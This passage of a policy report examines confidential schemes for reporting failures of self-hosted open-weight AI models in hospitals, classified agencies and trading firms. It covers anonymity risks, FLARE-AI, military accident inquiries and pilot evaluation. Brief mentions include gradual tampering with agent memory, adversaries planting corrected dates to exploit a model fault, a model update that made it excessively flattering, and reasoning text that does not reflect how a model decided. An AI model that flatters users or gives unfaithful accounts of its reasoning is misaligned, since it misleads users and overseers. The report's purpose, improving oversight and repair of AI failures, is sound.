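- the autonomy the hospital meant it to have and the autonomy it had in practice, in case a nurse who was supposed to approve each booking had stopped looking;
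- the chain of delegation, meaning who or what started the task and whose permissions the agent was using;
- the messages between the two agents.

Several of these fields compare what the designers intended with what happened, which can point to a cause. If the agent could have opened the patient's record and didn't, the likely cause is the model or its instructions. If it tried to book an urgent appointment and the calendar failed, the hospital should look at its software first.

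Pustozerova and colleagues wrote the list for attacks on agents, though they think the description of the agent could also be used for other failures. They leave open which fields should be compulsory. One field is for the tokens an agent uses to log in to other systems. The hospital should not send these, because anyone who obtained a working token could use it. Naming the account the agent used would be enough. The reasoning text should also be read with care because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

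Logs may also expire too soon. The EU's AI Act requires them to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could tamper with an agent's memory gradually, starting before the oldest surviving entry.

### How detail gives the author away

Every detail that helps the engineer also narrows down who could have written the report. Suppose 500 organisations run the model on their own machines and 50 of them are hospitals. Ten of those hospitals are in the region that the report names, and a quarter of hospitals in any region run the faulty version. A report that gives all three details leaves 2.5 candidates on average. A random guess at the author would be right nearly 40% of the time, and a journalist could phone the candidates and see which would not deny it. If the report leaves out the region, 12.5 candidates remain on average, and a guess is right 8% of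 the time.

Details like these are called quasi-identifiers, which *Assessing the risk of re-identification arising from an attack on anonymised data* (2022) defines as attributes that don't identify anyone directly but can do so in combination. A common safeguard, k-anonymity, requires at least k records to share each combination that appears in the data. *t-Closeness through Microaggregation* (2015) explains that the chance of linking a record to the right person or organisation is then at most 1/k.

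An average of 2.5 candidates does not guarantee even a k of 2. Each of the other nine hospitals in the region has a one-in-four chance of running the faulty version, so there is a 7.5% chance that none of them does (0.75⁹ ≈ 0.075), in which case the report identifies the hospital that sent it. The scheme's staff could rule this out only with a list of who runs which version. Nobody keeps such a list for downloaded models, so the staff would have to estimate.

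The risk also depends on who reads the report. *Improving data utility in differential privacy and k-anonymity* (2013) notes that whoever releases data cannot know what each recipient already knows. A journalist may not know which version of the software any hospital runs, but the supplier does. If it sold that version to six hospitals, it starts with six candidates instead of 500. The companies best able to fix the fault may therefore also be the most likely to recognise the report's author.

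We can use the rule for when deployers report to work out how much anonymity would be enough. In the last row of that table, where outsiders have a 1% chance of discovering the failure and the loss after reporting is $1 million, the deployer reports only if the chance of exposure is below about 2%. If every correct guess counts as exposure (a harsh assumption, since a guess is not proof), the report must fit about 50 possible authors. It could say that its author is a hospital, but not give the region or the version.

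The engineer needs the version much more than the sector. If her copy gave the version but omitted both sector and region, it would leave 125 candidates. But instructions for sorting patients' messages reveal the sector anyway, which brings the number back to about 12. The region is easier to omit, although some developers told Longpre and colleagues that they want it for legal reasons. It also has to stay out of the public warning, because the developer can combine that with its own copy. For a failure like this one, removing details cannot hide the hospital from the developer, so the hospital also needs the developer's promise not to try to identify it.

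### Four ways to reduce the risk

| Remedy | How it protects the author | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse categories | More organisations fit the description | The engineer may not be able to reproduce the fault |
| Delay | Readers find it harder to connect the report with a complaint or a news story | The fault continues in the meantime |
| Pooling | The recipient publishes only when several organisations have reported the same fault | The first report has to wait, and a rare fault may never appear |
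| Intermediary | Staff question the author, then delete the name | The scheme needs skilled staff, and nobody can ask the author later questions |

Coarse categories work best for public statistics. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standard reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports. They acknowledge that rare combinations either identify someone or disappear when the publisher removes small groups. Removing those groups can hide unusual failures, which are often the ones engineers most need to hear about.

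Delay is reasonable for a published account but dangerous for the notice to the developer. NASA holds each railroad report for at least 30 days, and a hospital's model could misfile many messages in that time.

Pooling is slow as well. If one in ten of the 125 organisations running the faulty version reports it in a year, a pool of five reports takes nearly five months to fill. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that a competitor could submit crafted reports and use the published totals to work out details of a rival's incident. With a pool of five, for example, the competitor could file four false reports, wait for a genuine one to trigger publication, and subtract its own from the totals.

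An intermediary lets someone competent see the full report before anybody removes details from it. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, argue for an independent third party to oversee reports of attacks on AI, and observe that AI vulnerabilities are hard to share or reproduce without disclosing the data or the model. An intermediary with its own copy of the model could reproduce the hospital's error and send the developer only a test case. However, the developer may think of its best question after a first attempt at a repair, weeks after the intermediary's staff have deleted the name of the report's author. A reference code could solve this by letting the author log in and answer questions anonymously.

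A scheme that has the resources for only one of the four should choose the intermediary. It can then delay its public account, use broad categories in its statistics and reserve pooling for faults that are not urgent.

### Finding the part that failed

The same model can behave very differently on a developer's service and on somebody else's server. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can use tools by writing structured requests, known as tool calls, that other software carries out. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer tried it on vLLM, a program for running models. A test of 4,000 requests had produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no formatting errors on Moonshot's service, but it produced only 218 valid calls on vLLM, less than a fifth as many.

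The engineer assembled the model's input by hand, bypassing the part of vLLM that normally does this, and most of the failures disappeared, so the weights had not caused those failures. vLLM had dropped a setting that signals the model's turn to answer. It also reformatted empty messages, which put stray text in the input, and rejected some usable requests because their labels were slightly wrong.

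After Moonshot corrected the files it distributes with the model, the number of successful requests rose more than fourfold. Over 300 faulty requests remained, partly because the model sometimes tried to use tools it had not been given, a known fault of the model itself. Moonshot's service hides this fault with a filter that allows only the available tools, so an engineer who tested a self-hoster's complaint on that service would probably see nothing wrong.

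Moonshot has since published tests that help users tell a defect in the model from a mistake in running it. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that wrong settings had caused a significant share of the complaints about poor test scores. The full set of tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Many hospitals have less equipment than that, but an intermediary could run the tests for them. Other developers would have to publish tests for their own models.

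For the misfiled message, a recipient could change one part at a time and repeat the test.

| What the recipient does | Likely cause if this removes the error |
|---|---|
| Restores anything staff left out when they entered the message | The user |
| Gives the model the complete message directly | Surrounding software, which may have cut it short |
| Uses the developer's recommended settings | The settings |
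| Replaces the hospital's instructions with simple ones | The instructions |
| Replaces the supplier's weights with the original release | The later training |

If the error survives all of these changes, it probably comes from the original model. But the supplier's training might cause errors only in combination with the hospital's instructions, in which case changing either would remove them. Ezell and colleagues accept that their categories of cause overlap and recommend using whichever best helps to find a remedy. Small effects also take many runs to detect. If a change halves the error rate from 10% to 5%, the recipient needs roughly 430 runs with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A computer can do these runs overnight, but someone has to set them up.

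Even developers can struggle to explain their own models. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 OpenAI update that made a model excessively flattering. OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined to cause it. A reporting form should therefore ask the hospital what it saw and not require it to name a cause. Researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted similarly doubted that people could tell whether training data or instructions had triggered a flaw.

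### When nobody clearly owns the model

Suppose the supplier had instead started from a version of the original release that an anonymous user had altered and uploaded to Hugging Face. The recipient would test each version in order, beginning with the original. If the original makes the error, its developer and everyone who built on it need to know. If the error first appears in the anonymous user's version, there may be nobody to contact.

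The law and model documentation do not always settle who is responsible. Tse and colleagues explain that under European rules a company that modifies a general-purpose model can become its "provider" only if the modifications go far enough. A little extra training on medical text may not qualify. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that model cards, the descriptions published with a model, cannot allocate responsibility between the original developer and those who adapt the model. It adds that permissive licences leave little legal room to restrict what later users do. Bieringer and colleagues list ownership of a vulnerability among the unsolved problems.

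A scheme needs a default recipient for reports, and the best candidate is the company that sold the product to the hospital. That company chose the altered version of the model, has a contract with the hospital, and can switch to another model. The scheme could also ask Hugging Face to put a warning on the download page. If the hospital had built its own system, it would have to make the repair itself, and the report would mainly serve to warn others.

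Altered models also make it harder to keep the hospital anonymous. If the hospital did the last round of training, the weights exist nowhere else, so anyone who later obtains the file can use the checksum to identify the hospital. The intermediary should replace the checksum with the name of the nearest public version of the model.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, an open-source system released on 1 July 2026, lets someone write one report and send it to every organisation that needs it. Longpre and colleagues developed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Hugging Face.

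The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the system does not accept and redirects to the authorities. The first two answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, and the full version has up to 30. Optional fields cover the steps to reproduce the flaw and statistics on how reliably it occurs, so a hospital could enter most of what an engineer needs.

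The system then produces a file that other software can read and suggests recipients based on the model named in the report. The person reporting chooses from developers, government agencies, incident databases and coordinating bodies. One coordinating body is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long arranged fixes for software flaws that affect several companies. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's experts will review reports from FLARE-AI, contact the affected developers and integrators where warranted, and can issue the public identifiers that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. The center's help could be the most useful part of the system for a hospital.

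FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at its launch. It delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Security researchers had tried early versions on flaws they had already found, which helped to remove confusing terms. Nobody had yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

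FLARE-AI lacks several protections that a deployer afraid of exposure would want. It gives no legal protection, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves difficult questions about liability unanswered. It also has no staff of its own to question the reporter and rewrite the report before it goes out. Software scans the free text for personal information, which should catch a patient's name but not the combination of sector, region and version that identifies a hospital. Contact details are optional, but the technical description lists a "reporter identifier" among the required fields. This may be only a scrambled code, since the system is designed to disguise identities that way, but a hospital's lawyer would want to confirm this.

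Sending a report to many recipients also increases the risk of exposing its author. If each recipient has an independent 2% chance of doing so, sending the report to ten raises the chance to about 18%. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so nobody can demand them from it, but every recipient may keep a copy.

Self-hosted models are especially prone to flaws that spread from one model to another through further training, but Longpre and colleagues leave these flaws to future work. The hospital can work around some of these gaps because FLARE-AI lets people download a finished report without sending it to anyone. The hospital could fill in the form and give the file to a confidential intermediary, which would decide what each recipient should see.

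### From a fix to a better copy

A developer that receives the report may have thousands of others to read. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, an open-source data transfer program with billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes how AI-written reports of invented flaws overwhelmed the project, which stopped paying rewards for reports at the start of February. Later reports were much better, but there were still a great many. Each takes hours or days to assess, and few include a fix. An engineer with that workload is more likely to pick up a report with a test she can run in a minute.

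Stenberg finds that he can usually repair a flaw in curl quickly once he has confirmed it. Models are often harder to repair. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities, which have a specific and feasible technical fix, from behavioural flaws. Most of the problems Transluce finds in models are behavioural flaws, and the misfiled message is one too. No single line of code makes the model ignore breathlessness, and training it to be more cautious might make it mark so many messages urgent that nurses stop trusting the label.

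Before it has retrained the model, the developer can recommend different instructions for it, or a simple rule in the surrounding software that sends any message mentioning breathlessness straight to a nurse. A hospital can adopt either without replacing the model's weights. These measures are crude and will catch some harmless messages, but they can protect patients while the developer works on a proper repair.

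A proper fix helps only the deployers who install it. When Moonshot corrected Kimi K2's files on Hugging Face, anyone who had already downloaded them still had the faulty versions, and the vLLM project had to advise users to check the date of their copy. Some fixes had to be made in vLLM, the program that runs the model, so a deployer might have to update both the program and the model files.

Updating is harder still for the hospital because its supplier trained the old weights on medical text, and the developer's new weights do not include that training. The supplier has to repeat it, and the hospital then has to test the result on its own messages, because an update that fixes one error can introduce another. A cautious hospital might reasonably put this off, particularly if it has seen only one misfiled message.

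Deployers also have to learn that an update exists. The developer has no list of who downloaded the model, and an intermediary that has deleted the name on a report can't notify even the hospital that filed it. The scheme could publish the status of each case under its reference code and send notices to any deployer that subscribes, whether or not it has filed a report. If a notice reaches 100 of the 125 organisations running the faulty version and 40 of them install the update, 85 organisations will still have a model that misfiles messages.

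Hospitals that do install the new version can test it with the invented message from the original report. If the old version made the error once in 20 attempts, and the new one gets the message right 59 times in a row, the error has very probably become rarer. The hospital should then try other urgent messages, in case the developer has fixed only that example.

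## Reporting from classified and commercially secret deployments

An organisation whose real messages are secret can also report a failure using an invented message, like the one a hospital uses to test an update. Suppose an intelligence agency runs the same open-weight model on an air-gapped network to sort its officers' reports into urgent and routine. On the 2nd of the month, an officer reports that an arms convoy will leave on the 14th, then corrects the date to the 4th later in the same report. The model uses the first date and files the report as routine. An analyst opens it on the 5th, after the convoy has left.

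### When reporting is itself an offence

The analyst cannot lawfully tell MITRE or the model's developer what happened. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2013) describes criminal, civil and administrative penalties for disclosing classified information without authority. A promise not to punish the agency for the sorting error would not remove these penalties, because the offence would be sending the report. Neither a non-profit nor a regulator that received the report could waive them.

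A confidential scheme can protect a hospital by keeping its name secret, but this does not protect an analyst who reports a failure in a classified system. She makes an unauthorised disclosure as soon as anyone without a security clearance reads her report. Anonymity would make her harder to catch, but the disclosure would still be illegal, so a scheme that relied on anonymity would depend on people breaking the law.

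Cleared staff can lawfully complain to inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress, among others. These channels exist for wrongdoing and serious problems, and none of them carries reports to the developer. A new executive order may also make it harder for government contractors to approach Congress. Agencies can suspend or bar contractors that do not comply with it, according to *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (Wakeman, 2026).

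### Secret failures and secret settings

The model used a date that the text had withdrawn, and it would probably make the same mistake with an everyday text such as a bakery order. Somebody may therefore be able to describe the failure without revealing the secret setting in which it happened. In other cases the failure itself is secret. For example, a model that searches satellite photographs might overlook missile launchers parked beside a certain kind of building. Anyone who learned of this could hide launchers there, so no rewording would make the failure safe to publish.

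The leading American case on state secrets, the Supreme Court's *US v Reynolds* (1953), arose from an ordinary failure in a secret setting. A bomber was testing secret electronic equipment over Georgia in 1948 when one of its engines caught fire, and nine of the 13 people aboard died in the crash. Three widows sued and asked for the accident report, but the Court let the government withhold it. The families obtained the report decades later and argued that it contained evidence of negligence and no military secrets. In 2005 a federal appeals court refused to reopen the case, accepting that details of the bomber itself could once have been sensitive.

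The boundary is no clearer for AI. An adversary who knew that the agency used this model could plant a false date in a message and then correct it, so the date error is both an ordinary fault and a weakness in the agency's defences. American rules let officials classify vulnerabilities of systems that relate to national security, as well as combinations of harmless facts that together reveal something secret. A report that named the model, its fault and the agency could therefore be classified even if each of those facts was public.

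### The ban on classifying mistakes

The main American rules on classification are in Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). Section 1.7 forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to restrain competition, or to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". The director of ISOO, the office that oversees classification, confirmed in August that the order still sets the rules (*Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, 2026).

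The agency therefore may not classify the date error merely to avoid embarrassment. But the ban concerns only the motive for classifying, and an official who wants to avoid embarrassment can usually cite a permitted reason. The order requires a reasonable expectation that disclosure would damage national security, and almost any failure of a system that the agency relies on could meet that test. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper calls most classification decisions subjective and describes the CIA overruling the State Department on whether a document can be released.

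Staff often classify a new document by carrying over the marking from an existing one, without making a fresh decision. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 49 million of these derivative classifications and 58,501 original ones, a ratio of more than 800 to one. The analyst's note about the date error would probably become secret because the convoy report was secret.

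People who are allowed to see a document can challenge its classification, and under the order agencies must protect them from retribution. But the developer, which has the most use for the analyst's note, does not know it exists. Appeals are also slow. The ISOO director counted over 1,200 waiting for a decision, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. These include requests from the public for old records, so the backlog may exaggerate the wait for an internal challenge. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress* describes overclassification as a focus of its meetings in 2025, so the problem is at least officially recognised.

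Even a strictly enforced ban would not oblige anyone to report a mistake, and it would cover only classified information. According to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026), the Pentagon wants the defence secretary to be able to withhold some unclassified records too. Harper wants Congress to write the classification rules into law because she thinks leaving them to the executive branch produces too many secrets and too little oversight.

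The order also says that when secrets make up only a small part of a document, officials should put them in a separate classified addendum whenever practicable. This less well-known instruction may be more useful to a reporting scheme. A reporting form could put the fault and the model's version on an unclassified first page and details of the convoy in the addendum.

### How the US military investigates accidents

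The armed forces have long had to learn from failures they cannot discuss in public. After a serious accident, the US military runs two inquiries. The legal one gathers evidence for lawsuits, discipline and public release, while the safety one exists only to prevent another accident. Under the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), nobody may work on both inquiries into the same accident. According to a Department of Justice brief from the 1980s, the safety board shares facts and the names of witnesses with the legal inquiry but withholds confidential statements.

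Safety investigators can promise a witness confidentiality if they need to. They must make the promise explicitly and record it, and they may not offer it routinely to every witness. The promise covers only what the witness tells them, so a mechanic who repeats his account to the legal inquiry has no protection there. The military may not use the confidential statements to discipline anyone or to decide who is liable for damages. If investigators discover that a crime helped cause the accident, they must stop and notify the authorities. *Promise of confidentiality*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets nearly the same rules for the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites.

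The courts first protected these statements after a B-25 bomber crashed near Denver in 1956. A pilot had reported that a propeller was spinning too fast, and Jack Machin, the only survivor, sued United Aircraft, which had made the propeller assemblies. He wanted the Air Force's accident report as evidence. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the Air Force withhold what private parties had told its investigators, any conclusions based on those statements, and its own deliberations about policy.

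The court reasoned that the investigators could not compel anyone to testify, so they depended on witnesses who trusted their promise. The Air Force's inspector general added that manufacturers' experts "could not be expected to find their company at fault" if others could use their reports against it. The court saw no such problem with the Air Force mechanics who had examined the wreckage, because the prospect of a lawsuit would not inhibit their work. It told a lower court to read the mechanics' reports and decide which parts Machin could have.

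The second case began in 1973, when Captain Richard Hoover was severely injured ejecting from a jet whose engine had failed. He sued the companies responsible for the ejection equipment, and two of them wanted the confidential statements that he and the airman who had rigged his parachute had given to the safety inquiry. *Machin* prevented them from getting the statements through the lawsuit, so they filed a public-records request. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the request, because otherwise anyone could get round the privilege with a records request. The companies had largely conceded that the privilege applied, and the Court assumed that it did without deciding.

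Samuel Alito, who argued the case for the government and later became a justice, offered some evidence that the promise works. According to the U.S. Supreme Court transcript, he said that Air Force investigators had compared the statements the same witnesses gave to the two inquiries in hundreds of cases, and that the confidential statements frequently contained valuable information missing from the others. This is better evidence than most on reporting schemes because it compares two accounts by the same person. However, the Air Force made the comparison itself, and the two inquiries may have asked different questions.

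An agency could copy this arrangement for AI. The analyst might admit to a safety investigator that she had stopped checking the routine pile weeks earlier, something she would be reluctant to tell anyone who could discipline her. The investigator has a security clearance, so she commits no offence by talking to him, and a promise of confidentiality can encourage her to speak openly. Both inquiries could use the model's logs, which are similar to the mechanics' findings.

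The protection also keeps lessons from people who need them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps* describes a programme that gives maintenance crews the full findings about accidents, but only after they have taken annual training and signed a nondisclosure agreement. The Air Force's *PSI Cover Sheet* (2023) warns readers that they can face prosecution or dismissal for disclosing such findings without permission.

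### Keeping reports inside the government

The simplest route for the agency is to report to another part of the government. Two presidential memorandums of June 2026 are steps towards such reporting. The first, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), ordered officials to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, including "reporting requirements", within 90 days. By early December they did not seem to have published one, though they may have issued it in secret. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" broadly enough to include technical malfunctions, which would cover the date error, but the term appears nowhere else in its public text.

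The second is the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026). It gave the director of the National Security Agency 60 days to recommend new standards for reporting incidents. A committee would then have 60 days to adopt them, and agencies another 60 to update their own policies. If everyone took the full time, agencies would finish around 9 December. Agencies would report incidents to the director or to one of three chief information officers. The memorandum does not mention developers.

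These are cybersecurity rules, so they may not cover a model that misreads a date on a secure machine. One of their stated purposes is to "drive accountability for owners and operators". In the military's arrangement, the legal inquiry handles accountability, and an agency that wanted candid reports would need a separate safety channel.

Internal reporting can cover failures that involve any kind of secret, including the overlooked missile launchers, and it can warn other agencies that use the same model. But the reports don't reach the developer, so failures that only the developer can repair are not fixed. A hospital that uses the same model never learns about any of the reported failures.

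The military's accident rules suggest a partial remedy. A contractor may see privileged safety information for a stated safety purpose if the company and each employee with access sign nondisclosure agreements. It may use the material only for its contract, and must return or destroy it afterwards. Contractors not directly supporting the investigation never see the confidential witness statements. A developer with cleared staff and a defence contract could receive the convoy report on similar terms, but one that had only put its weights online probably could not.

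### Using a cleared intermediary

A cleared intermediary would do NASA's job on a classified network. Its staff would read full reports from several agencies, question the people who wrote them and release versions without the secrets. In the military, only a service's safety centre may release such a version of a privileged accident report. The centre removes names, the date and place, the equipment's identification number and any other detail that could identify the accident or a confidential witness. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of the identification number is the checksum of a copy the agency has altered.

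The military does not release a report of an accident, even with identifying details removed, if the sequence of events alone would reveal which accident it was. An intermediary would be unable to release reports of similarly distinctive AI failures, and there may be many of these, since an agency could be the only organisation using a model for a particular task. The agency could also delay or block a release, because the intermediary could not overrule its classification decisions.

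Reports that are harmless separately might together show which agencies depend on which model, so officials could classify the collection. The intermediary might then see a pattern that it could not describe to anyone outside.

The government has no such body for AI errors. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) describes a planned clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. It could perhaps house one, but ordinary mistakes by a model fall outside the clearinghouse's subject.

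### Rebuilding the failure on harmless text

In the third route, the agency keeps the convoy report on the secret network and sends the developer a harmless message that triggers the same fault. To write that message, staff replace the report's place names, then the convoy, then the agency's definition of "urgent", and run the model after each change. If the model still uses the withdrawn date when the text is about a cake, they can describe the fault in one sentence: when a message corrects a date, the model still uses the original one.

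An official has to confirm that this sentence is unclassified, because a summary of a classified document normally takes on the document's marking. If a contractor's employee writes the sentence and thinks it might need classifying, the executive order gives the agency 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

Someone then downloads the same public release to an ordinary computer and writes a new test from the approved sentence. Writing a new message is safer than editing the original, because editing could leave traces of the original's length, layout or phrasing. The figures in the table are invented.

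| Part of the report | On the secret network | In the version sent out |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A convoy leaves on the 14th, corrected to the 4th | A customer wants a cake on the 14th, corrected to the 4th |
| Instructions | The agency's own rules for sorting reports | Mark anything due within three days as urgent |
| Model | The agency's copy | A fresh download of the same release |
| Errors in 100 runs | 18 | 14 |
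| Source | The agency | An unnamed user |

The two error rates are too close to tell apart with 100 runs each, so the new message probably reproduces the fault. The agency gives the report to an intermediary that also handles reports from hospitals and banks, and the developer does not learn who found the problem.

When the developer releases a correction, the agency carries the new weights into the secret network and tests the model on both messages. If the model sorts the cake order correctly but still misfiles the convoy report, the two errors had different causes and the staff have to start again. The developer cannot install the correction itself, because the June policy on AI says vendors must not be able to make material changes to these systems without the government's knowledge and approval.

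This route loses faults that disappear when the secret content is replaced, such as errors triggered by military abbreviations or a rare dialect, and faults that come from classified training, which no public copy has had. Many agent failures that involve dozens of steps through secret databases will also be too hard to imitate. Suppose that 60% of failures survive the change of subject, 80% of those recur on the public copy, and officials approve 90% of the remainder. The developer would then receive about 43 of every 100 failures. These percentages are guesses, and no agency seems to have published a trial.

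Officials may still refuse to release the cake order, arguing that an adversary could exploit the fault. But an adversary can download the model and look for the fault too, and the agency's own copy remains unrepaired while the agency stays silent. American agencies already face this choice when they discover flaws in ordinary software, and they use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose them. The case for silence is stronger for the missile launchers if the fault came from the agency's own training of the model and outsiders have no copy to test.

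### What a rival could infer

A company is allowed to disclose its own secrets, so a trading firm that reports its model's error usually commits no offence. But the firm could lose money by reporting, and a promise not to punish the firm would not prevent that loss.

Suppose the firm's model reads company results and treats the phrase "losses narrowed" as bad news. A rival who saw a full report would learn which model the firm uses, which market it trades in, and perhaps how large a surprise makes it sell. Until the firm corrected the error, the rival could buy cheaply from it whenever the phrase appeared. The firm could instead reproduce the failure using the accounts of an imaginary bakery. That would hide its strategy, but a rival could still learn of the fault and exploit it, so the recipient of the report has good reason to delay any public warning until the firm has at least a temporary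 fix.

The firm should also get a written promise of confidentiality before it sends anything valuable, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If the recipient is a federal agency, an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act lets it withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* concerns a dispute with the FAA over applying that exemption to documents about aircraft engine designs.

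Employees have less freedom to report failures than the firm does. American law protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. An AI system's misreading of "losses narrowed" breaks no law, so an employee who reported it to an outside scheme without permission could be sued.

### Sharing among rivals

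Competition law limits what rivals may tell one another, but it leaves considerable room for reports of technical faults. American courts generally ask whether an exchange of information between competitors is likely to harm competition. Reporting that a model repeatedly uses withdrawn dates is much safer than sharing current prices or future plans, unless the report also reveals what a company pays for the model or when it will launch a product.

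Members of a scheme must also be careful how they respond to a warning. If ten hospital groups read about a fault and agree at a meeting to change supplier, the supplier could accuse them of a boycott. They are unlikely to have a problem if each group makes that decision separately.

US antitrust agencies used to give hospitals numerical guidelines for sharing information about prices and wages. They would normally leave an exchange alone if a third party ran it, the data was more than three months old, and each statistic combined figures from at least five providers, with none supplying more than a quarter of the data. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, and the Justice Department called it too permissive about information sharing. A three-month delay would make little sense for a fault that misfiles urgent messages, but having an independent third party receive the reports is still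 a sensible precaution. The third party can remove commercial details and send members a warning that covers only the model. If members read one another's reports, as they might under SAFE, they would need closer legal supervision.

Congress created an antitrust exemption in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. The exemption would help companies report attacks on a model, but probably not ordinary errors.

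Some confidentiality rules resemble classification more closely, because the company cannot waive them itself. American bank regulators, for example, generally forbid banks to reveal examiners' findings without permission. If an examiner notices that a bank's model misreads dates, the bank would generally need permission to send that finding to a reporting scheme. But it can usually look for the same error in its own logs and report what it finds there, because the rule does not generally cover records that the bank keeps for its own business.

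## Testing whether the scheme works

Nobody seems to have tried confidential reporting with organisations that run AI on their own machines. The first scheme should therefore be a pilot to test whether these organisations will report failures that outsiders would not otherwise see.

### Designing a pilot

Hospitals that use the same open-weight model to sort patients' messages would be good first members of the scheme. A fault at one hospital is likely to appear at the others, and doctors can judge whether the model chose the right label. The hospitals would have to keep logs, because nobody can look for unreported failures without them. This requirement favours well-run hospitals, so the results might overstate how well the scheme would work at others. Intelligence agencies and trading firms have more to lose from a leak and could join once the scheme had a record of keeping reports confidential.

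If 40 hospitals volunteered, the organisers could randomly choose 20 to start immediately and have the other 20 start 18 months later. Auditors would check messages at all 40 from the beginning. If errors fell equally in both groups, the cause would more likely be an improved version of the model than the reporting scheme. The organisers would have to share urgent warnings with the waiting hospitals too, because withholding them would be unethical. The pilot would therefore be better at measuring the effect of having somewhere to report than the effect of the warnings.

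Three years is a reasonable minimum for a trial, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) gave each railroad in its first trial five years. The recent freight trial has been extended to about 18 months, and the FRA describes its launch as hurried. The launch took two days, with training sessions held between jobs, so people who were off work or hired later missed the training. Hospitals have night shifts and high staff turnover, so they would need to repeat the training regularly.

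The organisers should promise only what they can deliver. Without a new law, they cannot keep a report out of court. The pilot should therefore take reports of near misses directly but receive reports of harmful failures through the hospitals' patient safety organisations, whose reports already have some legal privilege. The organisers can promise to delete the author's name by a fixed date and to tell the author what came of the report. The health regulator should put in writing the restriction on its use of reports, and the developer should put in writing its undertaking not to identify the hospital. These promises have to outlast the pilot, because a nurse who reports in its last month could still face consequences years later.

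Before the first report arrives, auditors should measure how often the model already misfiles messages, and the organisers should write down which results would lead them to expand, change or close the scheme. The FRA set three questions for its trial: what the system needs to start successfully, how it affects safety and safety culture, and what sustains it. The organisers of an AI pilot should also ask whether developers can use the information they receive.

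### Why a rising count proves little

A rise in reports can mean that people are reporting a larger share of failures or that more failures are occurring, and the reports alone cannot show which. Suppose the pilot scheme receives 20 reports in its first year and 40 in its second. The hospitals may have had 100 failures each year and reported 20% of them, then 40%. Or failures may have risen from 100 to 200 while the reported share stayed at 20%. The number of reports also depends on the amount of activity. NASA received 107,879 aviation reports in 2019 but 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet and not because pilots trusted NASA less.

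Voluntary reports cannot give a failure rate, because a rate requires a full count of failures and a count of the occasions on which one could have occurred. A scheme for self-hosted AI has neither, since reporting is voluntary and nobody knows how many messages these models sort. The FAA considers NASA's reports very effective for identifying hazards but warns that they should not generally be used to determine trends. The public database is even less suitable for that purpose, because it holds only the reports that analysts selected.

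The organisers could instead ask a random sample of nurses how many misfiled messages they had seen in the past month, which would give a rate, though a rough one. NASA once surveyed pilots in a similar way, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the results. Pilots recalled 928 landings on a runway that another aircraft was occupying or crossing, and about 20 pilots accounted for more than half of them. Several gave round numbers, such as 100, 80 or 50, as people often do when they cannot remember exactly.

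### Estimating what the scheme misses

An audit can give a better estimate. Suppose the models in the pilot sort 200,000 messages in a year and the scheme receives reports of 40 failures. Auditors who have not seen the reports choose 50,000 messages at random and find 50 failures, 10 of which are also among the 40. The auditors have therefore found a quarter of the failures that the scheme knew about. If they found a quarter of all the others too, the total is

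40 × 50 / 10 = 200

and the scheme catches a fifth of the failures.

This method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals that they catch, mark and release. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* applies it to unrecorded deaths, using a formula that estimates the missing cases directly. For the pilot, the formula multiplies the 30 failures that only the scheme found by the 40 that only the auditors found, then divides by the 10 that both found. This gives 120 missed failures, which with the 80 known ones again makes 200.

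Multiplying the audit's count by four also gives 200 here, since the auditors read a quarter of the messages. The estimate from the overlap is more useful when auditors miss some failures. If they had recognised only 40 of the 50 failures, including 8 of the 10 on both lists, multiplying by four would give 160, but the overlap would still give 40 × 40 / 8 = 200.

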